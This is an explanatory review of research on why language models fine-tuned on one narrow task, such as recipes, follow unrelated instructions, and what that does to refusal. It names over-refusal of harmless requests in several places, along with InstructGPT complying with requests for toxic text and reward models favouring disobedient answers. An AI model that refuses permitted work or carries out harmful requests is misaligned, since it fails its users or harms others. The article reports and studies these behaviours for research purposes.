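# Why language models fine-tuned on a narrow task follow instructions outside it, and what this does to refusal

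## Instruction tuning, refusal and the intended scope of a model

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Companies use it to fit a general model to a single job, such as writing code or answering questions about a product's documentation. As a side effect, a model that learns one narrow task often starts to carry out every other kind of request, and a model that used to refuse harmful requests can refuse fewer of them after further training on harmless data. Both effects depend on what the model learned before fine-tuning.

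### What a base model does with a request

A large language model starts out as a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Given some text, it produces a likely continuation. Answers often follow questions in online text, but so do more questions, as on an exam paper. For example, a base model might continue "What is the capital of France?" by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

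*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes two examples of how GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, responded to instructions. When asked for a short story in French about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 returned three more requests for stories instead of a story. When asked the purpose of a list in a short Python function, it produced four multiple-choice options and didn't pick one. GPT-3 did answer the second prompt about half the time, so it could produce the answer, but a user couldn't rely on it to do so.

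### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many kinds of instructions, each with a good response attached. Developers put every pair into a fixed chat format, in which one marker opens the user's turn, another opens the assistant's turn, and an end-of-sequence token closes the response. The format shows where the instruction stops and the response starts. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, set out the training objective, which in shorter symbols is

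$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} -\log p_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th instruction in the data, $y_i$ is its response, and $k is the number of such pairs. $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $p_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that a model with those weights produces exactly $y_i$ when given $x_i$. The negative logarithm of this probability is a penalty that gets smaller as the probability rises. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for 0.5 and about 4.6 for 0.01. The sum and the factor $1/k$ average the penalty over the dataset, and $\min_{\theta}$ means that the goal of training is to find the weights that make this average as small as possible.

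The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the instruction and the tokens before it. The penalty for a response is therefore the sum of the penalties for its tokens, which is the same loss as in the original training. Lambert notes that the data changes and that developers mask the instruction, leaving its tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to produce responses but not to predict what users will ask.

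### InstructGPT and its two observations

Ouyang and colleagues built the InstructGPT family of models from GPT-3 in three steps. First, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with responses written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs, and the team used 33,000 prompts to train a reward model to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the fine-tuned model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

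More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and very little of it was code. The model still wrote a story about a frog in French and gave a plain, though not quite correct, explanation of a list in a Python function. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that their models had generalised instruction-following to areas where nobody had supervised them. They welcomed this because having people supervise every possible task would cost far too much.

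The evidence is thin by later standards. The team did not measure the behaviour quantitatively, and they chose prompts to illustrate it, although they did not select among the outputs. They also noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could already do these tasks with more careful prompting, so the ability to use French and Python came from the original training. The practice of responding to a request seems to be what carried over from the English data. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the models, likewise describes the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, and reports that it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training.

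The choice of instructions still matters. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two public collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0, using roughly a million examples from each. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79%. The team thought this was because the academic collections leaned towards tasks with easily scored answers, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming.

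Ouyang and colleagues also warned that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that in most cases they followed the user's instruction even when doing so could cause real harm. In their tests of toxic language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for toxic text. The training had made the model better at doing what the prompt asked, whether the request was for respectful or toxic text.

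This followed from a decision to have contractors put helpfulness to the user first in the training data. The team left refusal to later work, partly because harm depends on context. Someone building a toxicity filter, for instance, has a legitimate use for toxic text. OpenAI called reliable refusal an important open research problem.

### How developers train refusal

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the simplest method for training a model to refuse. Developers add harmful prompts, paired with safe refusals, to an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset and minimise the same loss over the combined set. Training then raises the probability of these refusals just as it does for any other response in the data. Citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, the paper reports that making these examples around 5% of the data is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of harmful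 prompts.

This procedure computes the loss on a refusal exactly as it does on a poem or a summary. It does not mark refusals as behaviour that later training must preserve, and once this round of training ends, the refusal examples have no further influence unless somebody includes them again.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons between better and worse responses. It tested these methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and found that the choice of method changed how the model computes a refusal internally, independently of the training data. No method achieved all three of the study's goals: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small targeted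 edits can correct. These are small models with published weights. The leading companies do not release their full training procedures, so the results may not apply to their products.

An aligned model, in the narrow sense that matters for refusal, has been trained both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. Definitions in the wider literature often include other properties, such as honesty.

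### Fine-tuning the finished model for one job

Lambert observes that a substantial amount of fine-tuning for applications now starts from models that have already been through all of this training. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes a service in which the customer supplies prompts with correct responses for a specific use. The customer can supply as few as 10 examples, though OpenAI suggests starting with 50 and reports improvements with 50 to 100. OpenAI is now winding the service down. New users can no longer join, but existing users can still train models for the coming months. Anyone can still download a model with published weights and fine-tune it.

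Developers often fine-tune models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues in *LoRA* (2021). It keeps an original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it to give $W_0 + BA$. For GPT-3, this can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. The model's behaviour can still change because it computes with the sum, not with $W_0$ alone.

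Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples to make a recipe assistant. Each instruction is "Recipe for" followed by the name of a dish, and each response lists the ingredients and then the steps, as in a dataset that Hewitt and colleagues used. After the model is released, one user asks for a leek soup recipe, another asks whether a freelancer can deduct the cost of a home office from income tax, and a third asks how to poison a colleague's lunch without anyone noticing.

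| Request | What the developer wants | The error, if the model does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe for leek soup | A recipe | Over-refusal |
| Question about income tax | A polite refusal that points back to recipes | Over-broad compliance, off-topic |
| How to poison a colleague's lunch | A refusal | Over-broad compliance, harmful |

### Two boundaries

The intended scope of a fine-tuned model is the set of requests that its developer wants it to carry out. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) argue that a model with a specific purpose should answer only queries that fit that purpose and refuse the rest. A coding assistant, for example, would refuse to write poetry. They use the term "scoping" for getting a model to behave this way.

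A model's intended scope has two boundaries. The job boundary separates what the product is for from everything else, so it varies by product. A tax question is out of place in a recipe assistant but appropriate in an accountant's assistant. The harm boundary separates acceptable requests from harmful ones. It stays much the same across products, and the company that built the original model has usually tried to teach it before any customer gets the model. A request can cross one boundary without crossing the other. A tax question put to a recipe assistant is harmless but outside its job. If a user asks the same assistant for a cake recipe that hides the taste of rat poison, the request is in a sense within its job, but it is harmful.

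Over-broad compliance means carrying out requests outside the intended scope, whether they are harmful or merely unrelated to the task. A recipe assistant that gives tax advice may embarrass its owner, cost money to run and mislead a user who trusts it, whereas one that explains how to poison a meal may get somebody killed. The two failures probably also have different causes, because an aligned model has been trained to refuse harmful requests but usually not questions about tax.

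A model's refusal boundary is the line it actually draws between answering and declining. This boundary can also be too restrictive, which leads to over-refusal: the model declines harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. A recipe assistant with the same fault might decline to say how to kill a lobster before cooking it.

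*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that reducing wrongful refusals must make a model less safe. Models trained only on the reasons for refusing declined fewer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones than models trained on responses with an explicit statement of refusal, whether or not those responses also gave reasons. Their safety was comparable.

Whether a refusal is a fault depends partly on the job the model is meant to do. A recipe assistant that declines a tax question is doing what its developer wants, but an over-refusal test written for general-purpose chatbots would count the same reply as a fault. This is one of several ways that refusal scores can mislead.

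### Where the recipe data are silent

The training data does not show how the developer wants the model to handle questions about tax or poison. It consists of 1,000 requests for recipes and 1,000 recipes, with no tax question followed by a polite refusal and no harmful requests. Each of the $k$ terms in the objective concerns a recipe, so two models that assign the same probabilities to those recipes have the same loss, even if one declines every other request and the other answers them all. The loss therefore does not favor the model the developer wants.

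The model's responses to the other two requests therefore depend on the starting model and on how training on recipes changes its behavior on other inputs. Hewitt and colleagues found that base models with such narrow training often follow other instructions, an effect they call implicit instruction tuning, rather than writing a recipe for every request or continuing text as before. If the company began with an aligned model, it could already answer tax questions because its makers had trained it to be generally helpful. Its refusal of the poisoning request comes from earlier training examples that the recipe data do not repeat.

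Hewitt and colleagues conclude that anyone who deploys a model trained for one task should test it for safety as well as quality, as if it were a general-purpose chatbot.

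## Experiments that train on one task and test on others

In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues tested how models respond to requests that their training data doesn't cover. They fine-tuned copies of two base models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024, on one narrow task per copy, then gave the copies general requests of the kind people send to chatbots. On four of the five tasks, the training avoided two problems that had seemed likely. It did not make the models perform their one task whatever the request, as a model trained on maths would if it answered everything with sums, and it did not damage them so badly that they produced unpredictable text of poor quality.

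### Five narrow datasets

The Python dataset, MBPP, pairs 374 short requests in English with the code that satisfies them. The maths dataset has 1,000 school word problems, each with a solution worked out in English and arithmetic. The recipe dataset, described earlier, has 1,000 dishes. The poetry dataset has 571 requests for a poem with a given title, each paired with the poem, which is often a famous one that the base model may already have memorised. In the chess dataset, each of the 1,000 inputs gives the skill ratings of two players, and the output lists the moves of a game between them.

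Hewitt and colleagues used the ordinary chat format and trained all of each model's weights. For each dataset, they tried 5, 7, 10, 15 and 20 passes through the data and kept the number that gave the best answers to their own 56 general prompts, on subjects such as photosynthesis and holiday planning. They then repeated the training five times and averaged the results. Choosing the number of passes this way probably favours general instruction-following somewhat, because a company building a recipe assistant would stop training when the recipes were good, regardless of how well the model answered other questions.

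### What the win rates measure

The experiments compared each single-task model with a copy of the same base model instruction-tuned on LIMA, a set of 1,030 varied instructions with carefully chosen responses. Both models answered the same requests from AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model picks the better answer in each pair and the scoring corrects for differences in length. The win rate is the share of comparisons the single-task model wins, so 50% means the two models are equally good.

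All the models used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. A good answer that a base model would produce once in ten random attempts therefore doesn't count unless greedy decoding also produces it.

| Training data | Examples | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python snippets | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
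| Maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The standard deviation over the five training runs was at most 1.1 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap between the base models and the models trained on maths, poems or recipes. More training data did not reliably raise the score. For example, Llama scored higher after training on 571 poems than after training on 1,000 recipes.

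A win rate measures how often a model's response beats its opponent's, not the share of requests that the model follows. A model could answer every request adequately and still score close to zero if its opponent answered each one a little better. Hewitt and colleagues therefore used a rough guide, in which the kind of text that base models produce tends to score in the low single digits and models that give reasonable responses score above about 10%. By that guide, the Python-trained OLMo only just counts as giving reasonable responses.

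One of the test requests asked how the US states got their names. Four of the five models answered in words, though some of the history was invented, such as the claim that Kentucky was named after a Colonel James Kent. The chess model replied with the opening moves of a game. In an informal account of the work, Hewitt and colleagues concede that the responses "aren't amazing", and in the table the instruction-tuned model won at least two thirds of the comparisons in every case. The poetry model's answer still needs explaining, because the model was trained only on poems but answered a question about state names in prose.

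### When the style of the training data returns

The models had not forgotten their tasks. To see when the training showed, Hewitt and colleagues gave the maths-trained model the instructions from LIMA and compared texts by means of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For an instruction $x$ and the model's response $y$, they plotted two quantities against each other:

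$$a(x) = \text{sim}(x,\ \text{maths problems})$$

$$b(y) = \text{sim}(y,\ \text{maths solutions}) - \text{sim}(y,\ \text{LIMA responses})$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of the embeddings, which is higher for texts that are more alike. A large $a$ means the request resembles a school maths problem. A large $b$ means the response looks more like a worked maths solution than a general answer.

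When requests closely resembled the maths problems, the maths-trained model responded in the style of its dataset, including the peculiar notation for calculations. It gave ordinary answers to most other requests, but kept ending them with four hash signs and a whole number, as every solution in the dataset does, even when the answer had nothing to do with numbers. Similarly, the recipe-trained model opened its answer about the states with a hyphen, as if starting a list of ingredients, but the rest was somewhat coherent.

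This analysis covers one model, and Hewitt and colleagues describe the pattern in words without fitting a curve or reporting a correlation. The pattern still suggests how a developer could miss the problem. If the company with the recipe assistant tests it on soups, cakes and perhaps cocktails, these requests are close to the training data and should produce neat recipes. The company would not learn from these tests how the assistant handles a question about income tax.

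### Why chess was different

After training on chess, almost everything the models produced was a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues speculate that this is partly because chess games begin predictably. Most open with one of a very few moves, so the first tokens of the response are nearly the same for every input. Training can make such an opening overwhelmingly likely after any input, and once a response begins with "1. e4", the most plausible continuation is more chess.

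The recipes also share a fixed opening, the hyphen, but they did not cause this failure. A hyphen can introduce a list of anything, including states, whereas a chess move commits the response to chess. A predictable opening may therefore cause the failure only when nothing but the training task can follow it. Chess is also the only dataset with no ordinary sentences in its inputs or outputs. Because only one of the five datasets caused the failure, and the datasets differ in many ways, these results cannot separate the possible causes.

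An older paper, *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022), reports a similar result for a different kind of task. The researchers fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a 13-billion-parameter model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another and answer "True" or "False". They then gave it trivia questions, with one worked example in each prompt. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers to the trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it also answered "True" or "False" more than 99% of the time when asked to translate English into German.

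Wang and colleagues also checked what the model was learning at each stage of training. They shuffled the labels in a copy of the dataset, so that it taught the form of the answers but not which answer was right. Then they compared the gradients from the two versions, which are the directions in which each would push the model's weights. The gradients were almost identical at the very start of training, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 by step 400. The model was mostly learning the form of the output first and the content later. If the same holds for chess, a model would learn to produce move lists before it learned much about how ratings affect play.

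Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, found a similar asymmetry with more tasks. They fine-tuned a small model, OLMo-1B, on 6,000 examples of one task at a time, either a classification task with a fixed set of labels or a generation task such as writing summaries. Fine-tuning on classification reduced performance on generation tasks by an average of 61.4%. Fine-tuning on generation caused essentially no loss on classification, but performance on those tasks was already at chance before fine-tuning, so it could hardly fall. In both studies, the damage came from training on outputs too restricted to contain a normal answer. Python code, poems and recipes are also restricted, but they are made mostly of words and leave far more room for a normal answer.

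### Experiments in which variety was essential

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*. They trained small language models to rewrite strings of letters. Each input contained a rule and a string, and the model had to apply the rule at the first place it matched. For example, a rule that turns "iss" into "art" changes "mississippi" into "martissippi".

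Each rule counted as one instruction. Zhang and colleagues fixed the training set at a million examples and varied the number of different rules in it, then tested the models on 100,000 examples with rules they had not seen. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never applied a new one successfully, even though they had seen thousands of examples of each training rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even when each rule came with only a handful of examples. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules. In *Only-IF*, an expanded version of this work, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) argue that models generalise to unseen instructions only if the training instructions are varied enough.

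The variety of the rules mattered as well as their number. In some runs, all the training rules followed one pattern, such as strings in which every letter appears several times in a row ("aaabbbccc"). These models could apply new rules of the same kind, but their accuracy on less regular rules was zero. Adding a second pattern did not help. Only models trained on enough rules from a mixture of three patterns could apply rules that followed none of the three.

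In another variation, some rules did not apply to the string, and the correct response was to copy it unchanged. Models trained on few rules copied every string, even when the rule applied. This resembles the chess result, where the model also gave the same kind of output for every input.

### Does pretraining explain the disagreement?

Zhang and colleagues trained the string-rewriting models from scratch, so the models had to learn everything they could do with a rule from the million examples. They had six layers and a vocabulary of 29 tokens (the 26 letters of the alphabet and three markers). Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, by contrast, had been pretrained on text that often contains questions with answers before they were fine-tuned on recipes.

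The two groups also count instructions differently. The recipe dataset names 1,000 dishes, so by the string study's method it might contain 1,000 instructions, which would put it at the upper threshold. But its instructions are all of one kind, and the real conflict between the results is over whether a model trained that way can follow other kinds. A string model trained on one kind of rule failed on others, while a language model trained on recipes could still answer a question about state names.

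Repeating the string experiment on a pretrained model would not settle this. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) explains that most pretrained models can already replace strings with high accuracy, so good performance after fine-tuning would not show what the fine-tuning had contributed. This explains much of the disagreement, because the small models needed several hundred rules to acquire an ability that most pretrained models have from the start.

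Zhang and colleagues therefore made the task harder. The model had to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the replacement with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, one of the two base models that Hewitt and colleagues used, on 40,000 examples. When the examples covered few different instructions, the model could handle only cases with nothing to replace. It got better at the full operation as the number of instructions grew.

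So pretrained models still need varied training data in some cases. A better explanation is that narrow training can bring out behaviour the base model could nearly produce already, such as answering a question in prose, but the model still needs varied examples to learn a new procedure. This fits both sets of results, though neither experiment was designed to test it.

Sun and Dredze provide some further support. They took published copies of OLMo-1B saved at many points during pretraining and fine-tuned them separately on single tasks. They tested each fine-tuned model with prompts in the exact format of its fine-tuning data and with prompts phrased as plain instructions. Matching the fine-tuning format mattered a great deal for copies from early in pretraining, but the two kinds of prompt worked about equally well for later copies. Sun and Dredze conclude that the early copies had probably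 not yet developed the ability to follow instructions, and that this ability came from further pretraining rather than from the fine-tuning.

Some of that ability could come from instruction data that developers mix into pretraining, which Hewitt and colleagues describe as increasingly common. They could not rule this out for Llama-2, so they also used OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally included any such data. Because the two models gave similar results, instruction data added to pretraining is unlikely to be the main cause, although ordinary web pages also contain plenty of instructions followed by responses.

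### How much a narrow dataset leaves out

Varied training data also helps pretrained models with everyday requests. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, another pretrained model, on UltraInteract, a collection consisting mainly of difficult maths, coding and logic problems. They measured instruction-following with IFEval, a set of more than 500 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length. With 20,000 UltraInteract examples, the model scored 25.3. When they replaced half of these with examples from OpenOrca, a much broader collection, the score rose to 43.9. Increasing the number of examples to 80,000 but using only UltraInteract did not help, and the model scored 24.7.

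These numbers are compatible with those of Hewitt and colleagues, whose single-task models also did much worse than a model trained on varied instructions. Narrow training gives a model a rough general ability to respond, but varied training gives it better control over the details. The rough ability is enough for over-broad compliance, since a recipe assistant can give harmful or embarrassing advice even if it misses the user's word limit.

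Mixing general instructions into the training data can even improve performance on the narrow task. Zhang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a programming model, on 20,000 coding examples, and it averaged 64.2 on four coding tests. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with general instructions raised the average to 67.1, but replacing 5,000 raised it only to 64.5. A developer who uses such a mixture is deliberately training the coding assistant to follow general instructions, which makes it even harder to keep the assistant within its intended scope.

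### Following instructions or preferring likely text

A model that answers a wide range of requests may have learned to do what an instruction asks, or only to produce the kind of helpful text that usually follows such a request. Both would usually lead to the same response. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish them in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, using reward models like the one that helped train InstructGPT. Each model had to choose which of two responses better followed an instruction, so guessing would be right half the time.

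They assembled 69 pairs of datasets, which they call distribution shifts. For each pair, they fine-tuned a reward model on the first dataset and tested it on the second. Most of their main results come from LLaMA-30B, fine-tuned with LoRA. Some shifts were large changes in topic or difficulty, such as from cooking to maths or from easy puzzles to hard ones. Others were designed to expose a specific mistake, such as a preference for agreeing with the user.

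On the large shifts, narrow training transferred well. A model trained to judge Python programs picked the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time. To allow for the limits of the model itself, Clymer and colleagues divide this kind of accuracy by the accuracy that the model reaches when it trains on the target task:

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on the first dataset}}{\text{best accuracy after training on the target task}}$$

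When the model was trained on Python and tested on history, this came to 87%, so training on code got it most of the way to the result it would have reached by training on history questions. That looks much like what Hewitt and colleagues found a year earlier with a different kind of model.

On the probes, however, the reward model trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions preferred plainly disobedient responses when the prompt offered a reward, such as $100, for disobeying. It favoured accurate and helpful answers even when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and it preferred answers that repeated common human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to judge responses by features that usually accompany instruction-following, rather than by instruction-following itself.

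One candidate is how probable the text is. A language model can choose between two responses without any fine-tuning by picking the one with lower perplexity, meaning the one it was more likely to produce. Across the test examples, the fine-tuned reward model made the same choice as this rule 70% of the time, but it picked the response that followed the instruction, as it had been trained to do, only 66% of the time. This is odd because the final layer of a reward model starts with random weights and has no built-in preference for likely text.

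Clymer and colleagues considered whether the model had learned the rule as a shortcut because it worked on the training data. If so, the model should have relied on the rule most after training on datasets where it worked best, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2. They lean towards another explanation, though they describe their evidence for it as weak. In this account, fine-tuning picks up features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner. Larger models did better on the large shifts, but on average they did no better on the probes.

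They note that their results may not carry over to models that write text, but the comparison still exposes a gap in the single-task experiments. Most requests to a chatbot ask for the sort of thing a helpful web page would contain, so a win rate cannot show whether a recipe-trained model is following the instruction or just writing a likely reply. The difference would matter if a developer told the model to decline questions about tax. Declining is an unusual response to a common question, so a model that had only learned to write likely replies might answer anyway.

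### Newer models

A search of the research literature from 2025 and 2026 found no direct repeat of the five-task experiment on models newer than Llama-2 and the first OLMo. The closest study is *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), in which Huan, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on maths problems. They used supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and separately used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and gets a reward when the final answer is correct.

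| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| None | 69.2 |
| Supervised, solutions from the teacher's "thinking" mode | 42.3 |
| Supervised, solutions from its "non-thinking" mode | 41.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 70.0 |

Supervised training on maths made instruction-following worse here, which seems to contradict the earlier work, but the two studies started from very different models. Llama-2-7B gave almost no usable answers before fine-tuning, while Qwen3-14B-Base already satisfied more than two thirds of a demanding test, so narrow training had much less ability to bring out and more to damage. The studies also used different amounts of data. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report about 40,000 worked solutions in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, against 1,000 in Hewitt and colleagues' maths dataset. A model can also fail an IFEval item while making a fair attempt at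 the request, for example by using a forbidden comma, so a score of 42 does not mean that the model went back to continuing text like an older base model or answered everything with maths.

Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published reasoning models and concluded that reinforcement learning preserves general abilities better than supervised training. Later experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may not be a general rule. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and the already instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both models got better at maths, but their scores on many other tests moved in opposite directions. Supervised training lowered Gemma's scores on every test outside maths but raised Qwen's on some of them. Cheng and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the training solutions, which came from a Qwen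 model and so were closer to what Qwen would have written anyway.

*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning (2026)* reports that, in every case tested, models fine-tuned on maths failed at competitive programming problems and models fine-tuned on code failed at maths. Some of these models had no pretraining. These problems are hard, though, so a model can interpret the instruction correctly and still fail to solve one.

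*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers (2026)* followed Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base through instruction tuning on code and concluded that a small amount of data was enough to bring out instruction-following. Its tests covered only programming, and it did not run the instruction-following tests on the untuned model, so it does not measure how much the tuning added. Neither study shows how a current base model fine-tuned only on recipes would respond to a question about tax.

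## Why so little training is enough

A thousand recipes contain nothing about income tax, so a model fine-tuned on them must draw on what it learned in pretraining to answer a tax question. Hewitt and colleagues propose that a base model already links instructions to suitable responses, but gives those responses too little probability to produce them. If so, fine-tuning only has to make responses in general more likely, and the links from pretraining determine which response the model gives.

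### Earlier evidence that tuning adds little

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *LIMA* that fine-tuning on about 1,000 carefully chosen examples could turn a base model into a strong instruction-follower. They proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which formats to use when responding to people. This is known as the superficial alignment hypothesis.

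According to Hewitt and colleagues, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2024) found that a base model would have chosen 77.7% of the tokens in a desirable response. Most of the differences were stylistic, such as transitional words, according to the summary in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025).

A small number of changes may still be hard to find. In an analogy from Hewitt and colleagues, a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

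Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure how much information a model needs to do a task well. They define the complexity of a task $T$, for a model with weights $\theta$, as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score of at least $\delta$ when it can use the model. The length includes any prompt, training data or added weights that the program contains. Nobody can compute the minimum, so the reported lengths are upper bounds found by searching for short programs.

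A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on school maths problems. Without any adaptation, the three models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Following instructions precisely took more information. The models reached their best scores on IFEval, which tests requirements that software can check, only with programs of slightly more than a megabyte. Olmo 3 7B reached at most 26.6% on IFEval when the team started from random weights, against 68.5% with pretrained ones. Critics of the hypothesis have objected that performance often keeps improving well beyond a few examples. These results fit that objection too, because fine control takes considerably more information than the very little needed for a rough ability to respond.

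### Training on responses alone

If the links already exist, a model should not need to see instructions during fine-tuning. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by deleting every instruction from the LIMA dataset and training on the responses, a method they call response tuning. The objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} -\log p_{\theta}(y_i \mid \text{empty string})$$

Response tuning trains a model on examples of good responses without the requests they answer. The response-tuned Llama-2-7B still won 43.3% of comparisons with a copy trained on requests and responses together, while the base model won 2.4%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

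Some responses begin by restating the question, which might have put the instructions back into the training data. GPT-4 found 99 such responses among the 1,030 and rewrote them. After training on the edited data, OLMo's win rate was 43.3%, though it varied more between runs. The words "user" and "assistant" in the chat markers might also have cued the model's behavior, so Hewitt and colleagues replaced them with "A" and "B". Llama's win rate was still 41.8%.

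An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran similar experiments on newer models and had three students judge the answers to 805 instructions. With LIMA as the training data, the students rated these shares of the answers unacceptable:

| Base model | Untuned | Responses only | Instructions and responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 13% | 7% |
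| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 96% | 5% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 99% | 17% | 14% |

Most of the gap between an untuned model and an instruction-tuned one therefore closes without any instructions in the training data.

An and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 news excerpts, none of them written in response to a request. The model answered varied instructions appropriately, in a concise style like that of the excerpts. GPT-4o had first cleaned up the passages and adjusted their tone, so this was not quite training on raw news.

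Leaving out the instructions made the model somewhat less precise. When An and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a larger dataset, Alpaca, the version trained only on responses met 69% of the separate requirements in a set of detailed prompts, while the version trained on instruction-response pairs met 77%. One prompt asked for exam questions, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The response-only model put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas.

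### Ranking the right response

Hewitt and colleagues also looked for the links in base models directly. They took two instructions at random, $x$ and $x'$, with their responses $y$ and $y'$, and checked whether the model satisfied

$$p_{\theta}(y \mid x) > p_{\theta}(y' \mid x)$$

A model succeeded on this test when it gave the right response to a request a higher probability than a good response to some other request. Random choice would succeed half the time. The base Llama succeeded 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. The rates for OLMo were 74.5% and 74.3%.

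Instruction tuning therefore did not improve the ranking. A base model can rank the two responses correctly but produce neither, because other text, such as another question, is more probable than both.

A model could often pass this test by matching topics, without representing how requests and answers relate, because an answer about tax shares many words with a question about tax. Length may also have affected the scores. The probability of a whole response falls with every added token, so a short wrong response can score higher than a long right one. Both problems affect base and tuned models alike, so they cast more doubt on the claim that base models understand instructions than on the claim that tuning leaves the ranking unchanged.

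### Three rules written by hand

The remaining test involved no training. Hewitt and colleagues left Llama-2-7B's weights as they were and adjusted its word probabilities with a small program. If $x$ is the text so far and $w$ is a possible next token, the combined model uses

$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{base}}$ comes from Llama and $p_{\text{rules}}$ from the program. $Z(x)$ is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The program gives each token a score $r$, and $p_{\text{rules}}$ is proportional to $e^{r}$. A score of 0 leaves a token's relative weight unchanged, while a score of −5 divides it by about 148.

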